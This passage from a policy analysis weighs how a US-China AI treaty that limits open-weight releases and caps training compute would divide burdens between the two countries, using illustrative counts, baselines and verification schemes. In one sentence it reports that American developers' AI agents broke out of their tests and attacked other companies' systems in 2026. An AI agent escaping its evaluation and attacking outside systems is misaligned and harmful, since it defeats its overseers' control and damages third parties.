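Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 15,824 of these units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many chips, running for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly a ninth of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that ChinaTalk reported for the largest actual Chinese training runs, which are smaller than the run in the illustration. The Treasury and the National Security Council helped write the rule, according to the Commerce Department bureau that issued it (BIS, 2026). The Treasury, whose secretary leads the American side of the AI dialogue, therefore helps decide how much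 a ceiling would burden China.

Negotiators could fix the baseline at a date before the talks began, such as 1 September 2026. The November rule would then count as a burden that Washington had added, and any later loosening would count as a concession. The controls already in force on that date would still make a ceiling seem to impose little burden on China, so negotiators should calculate the result with and without them.

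### A package of two rules

Suppose a treaty limits the release of model weights and caps the compute used in training runs. The figures here are illustrative. Over the first few years, the release limit stops 2 American and 5 Chinese releases, and the compute cap stops 8 American training runs and 1 Chinese run.

If a release and a run count equally, the United States loses 10 and China 6. If a release is worth three runs, the United States loses 14 (2 × 3 + 8) and China 16 (5 × 3 + 1). If a release is worth w runs, the losses are equal when 2w + 8 = 5w + 1, so w = 7/3, or about 2.3. To know which country loses more, negotiators need only agree on whether w is above or below 2.3.

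The balance can also change when a single company changes its plans. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba introduced its newest flagship Qwen model in November 2026 without publishing the weights. If a company also withheld the weights of one of the five Chinese models in the example, the treaty would stop only four releases.

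| Case | Release worth 1 run | Release worth 3 runs | Equal losses when a release is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | US 10, China 6 | US 14, China 16 | 2.3 runs |
| One Chinese company closes its model anyway | US 10, China 5 | US 14, China 13 | 3.5 runs |
| Looser chip controls let China plan three more large runs | US 10, China 9 | US 14, China 19 | 1.3 runs |

Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These models might be exempt if the release limit applied only to models with dangerous cyber abilities. The changes followed Beijing's draft export rules, so a fair baseline has to include both Chinese and American policy.

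A simple count also exaggerates the losses. A developer that planned a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would probably respond to a cap of 10^27 by training a smaller model. If better algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year, a run at the cap would match the original plan after about 18 months (log 5 / log 3 = 1.46 years). Months of delay would therefore be a better measure for training runs, but they work less well for releases, because a model above level C stays unpublished until the negotiators raise the level, which they might never do.

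### What a lost release is worth

The value of w depends on what people can use instead of the model they lose. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of releasing open weights, finds that restricting them preserves the advantage of powerful users when those users have substitutes and weaker users do not. If DeepSeek's next open model were withheld, an American bank could buy access to Claude, but a Chinese manufacturer could not and would have to rely on whatever closed services Chinese developers sold.

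The same paper gives reasons not to overvalue a model release. Users need computing power, data and skilled people to turn a model into something useful, and an early advantage can disappear once everybody has the same tool. Its example is cheap drones in Ukraine, which helped the weaker side at first but less after both sides had adopted them. American companies can download Chinese models too, so a limit on releases would take some of the same benefits from both countries.

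*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on when such agreements should end, suggests treating the main countries as rational actors with definite beliefs about AI's risks and benefits, then putting a number on each thing they want. Negotiators could estimate w for each country this way, but they would have to guess at beliefs that governments don't publish. The paper also assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If so, a few lost releases or training runs would matter much less to either country than the danger avoided.

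Washington and Beijing could honestly disagree about how much a release is worth. Let w be the value of a release in runs, and suppose each side counts its rival's losses as its own gain. The United States then comes out ahead by 3w − 7 and China by 7 − 3w, with each using its own estimate of w. If Washington thinks a release is worth one run, it sees itself losing by 4. If Beijing thinks a release is worth three runs, it sees itself losing by 2. Both would conclude that the package is tilted against them.

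If the values were swapped, Washington would see itself 2 ahead and Beijing 4 ahead, and both would want to sign. But governments may well value most whatever their own companies do best, which would produce the first outcome. The calculation also leaves out the safety that both would gain, which could persuade a country to accept a package that looks slightly unfavourable.

### How much of the difference does danger explain?

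In the clove cigarette case, judges accepted harm to imports only if it came entirely from a legitimate distinction. Negotiators could apply that test to each release the rule stops. Suppose independent testers remove the safeguards from the seven models in the example and find that three of the Chinese models and one of the American ones could help an amateur do serious damage. Danger would then explain those four stopped releases, but not the other three, whose models are merely good at general tasks.

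A narrower limit would stop only those four. If a release is worth three runs, the United States loses 11 and China 10, which is close to even. If a release is worth one run, the United States loses 9 and China 4, a wider gap than before. Negotiators might still prefer the narrower limit because it stops everything the testers found dangerous and nothing else.

Real evidence of this kind is scarce. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This shows that attackers use open models, but not how many of the attacks they could have carried out with a closed one. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November, in remarks published by The Straits Times, could help more than anything else on the official agenda, since the two governments would need to trust the same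 tests.

Nobody can sort training runs by danger in this way. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the resulting model's abilities, but no one can confidently predict those before the run, so they treat computing power as an available proxy. A compute cap therefore stops some harmless runs, and in the example most of them would be American.

### Ways to even out the burden

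Pairing a release limit with a compute cap is one remedy, since each rule mainly burdens a different country. Nobody appears to have proposed this pair for AI as a way of balancing burdens. The closest proposal is the forum post's, which would trade a treaty for an end to unilateral chip controls. Even that would be difficult now, because the two sides still disagree over AI chips and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

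Pairing rules has the advantage of adding a restriction, whereas other remedies weaken one. But it also makes each rule depend on the other. If Washington suspected a secret Chinese training run and suspended the cap, Beijing could respond by letting its companies publish their best models. Even if the governments restored the cap a month later, they could not recall the published models.

Several people have proposed basing rules on what a model can do instead of how it is released. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) wants every model, open or closed, to pass a review for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A neutral body would set the standards and authorised auditors would run the tests. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June, suggest that a joint technical working group could eventually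 lead to red lines for both open and closed models. They point out that open models are easier to check, because researchers anywhere can download and test them without trusting the developer.

MacCarthy's plan for enforcement is less neutral than his test. He suggests that cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face should host foreign open models only if they have American safety certification, and that China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Chinese developers would then need an American certificate to reach American users. Loke and Casper warn that both governments may be tempted to use safety standards against each other. Tests that the two countries wrote together, and that either could repeat, would reduce that risk for open models. For closed models, Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware on which evaluators could run a test approved by both sides,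 without either side seeing the other's sensitive data. They doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined government.

The SALT arrangement known as freedom to mix let each side divide one limit among its weapons as it liked. No one seems to be advocating it for AI. Under such a scheme, each country might have a limit of six points, with a release above level C counting as three points and a training run above the cap as one. In the example, the United States could keep six of its eight runs, or both its releases. China could keep two of its five releases. Each government could keep what it valued most within the limit, and the United States would give up 8 points and China 10.

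The points assigned to each activity would have to reflect its danger. If a release used only one point, China could publish all five models and carry out its one large run, so the treaty would not restrict it at all. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* gives a reason to doubt anyone could set these values well. It argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and that a model's parameter count is a poor measure of what it can do.

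Scher and colleagues propose phasing in their agreement, beginning with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions as political support grows. The stages are meant to make a strict treaty possible, and they would be the same for both countries. The draft also gives every country 120 days to list its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move them into declared sites. Epoch AI estimates that American companies own about fourteen times as many chips as Chinese companies, so American companies would have far more work to do by the same deadline.

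Nobody appears to have suggested separate timetables for the United States and China. American companies could have longer to move their chips, and Chinese developers could have a year or two to build up paid services before a release limit began. Inspectors could still count the American chips at the end of the longer period, but a Chinese developer might use its extra time to publish everything it could.

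Sharing the benefits of AI has more advocates than any other remedy on this list, mostly as a way of attracting countries with little AI of their own. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes an article committing governments to work in good faith on distributing the benefits of safe AI, but it doesn't specify how much anyone would receive. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) more specifically proposes that members share the consortium's results once experts have checked that they are safe, which would be cheap because copying a result costs almost nothing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that sharing might also appeal to leading countries that want a bigger share of the world market.

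China has more AI than these proposals assume, so the older American models in Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical agreement are a closer example of what Washington might offer. Access to newer models would make up for more of what Chinese users lost under a release limit, but it would also make distillation easier, and American companies would object.

Chips are another possible benefit, but Beijing may not value them as much as Washington does. FDD notes that after Trump approved the chip sales in December 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of the approved chips and exclude them from domestic subsidies. Before counting chip sales as compensation, a negotiator should find out how many chips Beijing would let its companies buy.

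Scheduled review matters most for compute, since a ceiling that doesn't restrict China for three years could restrict it severely in the fifth. The vetoes in the draft by Scher and colleagues would let a country keep an outdated limit that benefits it. If the limits expired every two years unless both governments renewed them, the country with a complaint would have more leverage, but the whole agreement could collapse over a minor dispute.

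*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects governments to prefer termination conditions that have worked in earlier treaties. The forum post favours "if-then" commitments, in which restrictions start only when models reach an agreed level of danger. But nobody seems to have proposed a review to remeasure each country's burden and adjust the rules to match.

### Secret plans and exaggerated losses

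Companies don't publish their training plans, and each government would have a reason to exaggerate what it was giving up. Past releases are a fairly good check on such claims, since anyone can count the models a company has published and see how capable they were. Training runs are harder to check. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors repeat part of the work in a facility that both countries trust. A few years of these records would show how fast each country's training runs had grown. But most of the necessary technology still needs years of development, and a register can't show what a company intends to do next.

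Negotiators could also make it expensive for a government to exaggerate its losses. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would fund the international body in shares they agree on. If each country's share rose with the number of large runs it said it would otherwise have carried out, a government that inflated its losses would pay more. The sums might be too small to matter to either treasury, but a government would also find it awkward to say that it would have made many dangerous releases.

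Exaggeration sometimes doesn't change the result. If a release and a run count equally in the example, China would have to invent four more stopped releases or runs to reach the American total of 10. But if a release is worth three runs, removing one Chinese release is enough to reverse the result. Negotiators could report the margin along with the totals and treat a narrow margin as a tie.

Cheating is a harder problem. The R Street Institute argues that when violations are hard to detect, an agreement constrains the party that honours it and benefits the party that breaks it. If China secretly carried out the one run the cap should have stopped, it would still look almost equally burdened in the totals, but it might have the world's strongest model. An effects test cannot capture this, so adequate inspection has to come before any argument about balance.

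### Should the burden fall on whoever creates the danger?

One could object that a rule against a danger should burden whoever creates it, and that equalising the burdens would be like paying a factory to stop poisoning a river. The objection is right about the four dangerous releases in the example, since neither country should receive extra chips or tariff cuts for not publishing a model that helps amateurs build weapons, even if most such models are Chinese.

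The objection is weaker when negotiators are choosing which dangers to regulate. Published Chinese models have helped hackers, but American developers' agents broke out of their tests and attacked other companies' systems in the summer of 2026. A treaty that limited only open weights would make China reduce its share of the danger and leave the American share alone. The objection itself would then support pairing rules, because each country would bear the burden of limiting the risks its own companies create. The objection also assumes that negotiators know how dangerous each activity is. Where they are mostly guessing, as when they judge a training run's danger by its size, they have a better reason to share the burden.

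### Equal burdens and safety

Correcting an unequal effect can weaken the rule itself. If Washington won an exemption for American open models to offset its losses under a compute cap, criminals could download those models as easily as Chinese ones. To avoid this, negotiators could first decide how much risk to accept, then compensate the more burdened country without changing the limit, for example with money, tariff concessions, or a longer deadline for moving chips.

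Equality between the countries can be a risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries and finds that the more alike they are, the less time each has to respond if the other makes a secret advance. In the main example, the follower has less compute and is six months behind. If the two instead have similar compute, the time to respond starts at the length of the lead and shrinks towards zero as compute grows, so the agreement needs more monitoring and ends sooner. According to the paper, its dates depend on the chosen inputs and do not predict how long a real treaty would last.

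On this model, a common ceiling that ended the American lead would be harder to sustain than a freeze or an equal percentage cut, either of which would preserve the lead. This gives Washington a safety argument for the kind of cap it would prefer anyway, and Beijing would be right to be somewhat suspicious of it. If, as Salib and Goldstein argue, China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, a less stable ceiling may be the only cap available. The two governments could make that ceiling safer by accepting more inspection than a freeze would need, although most of the additional inspections would probably be in American data centres.
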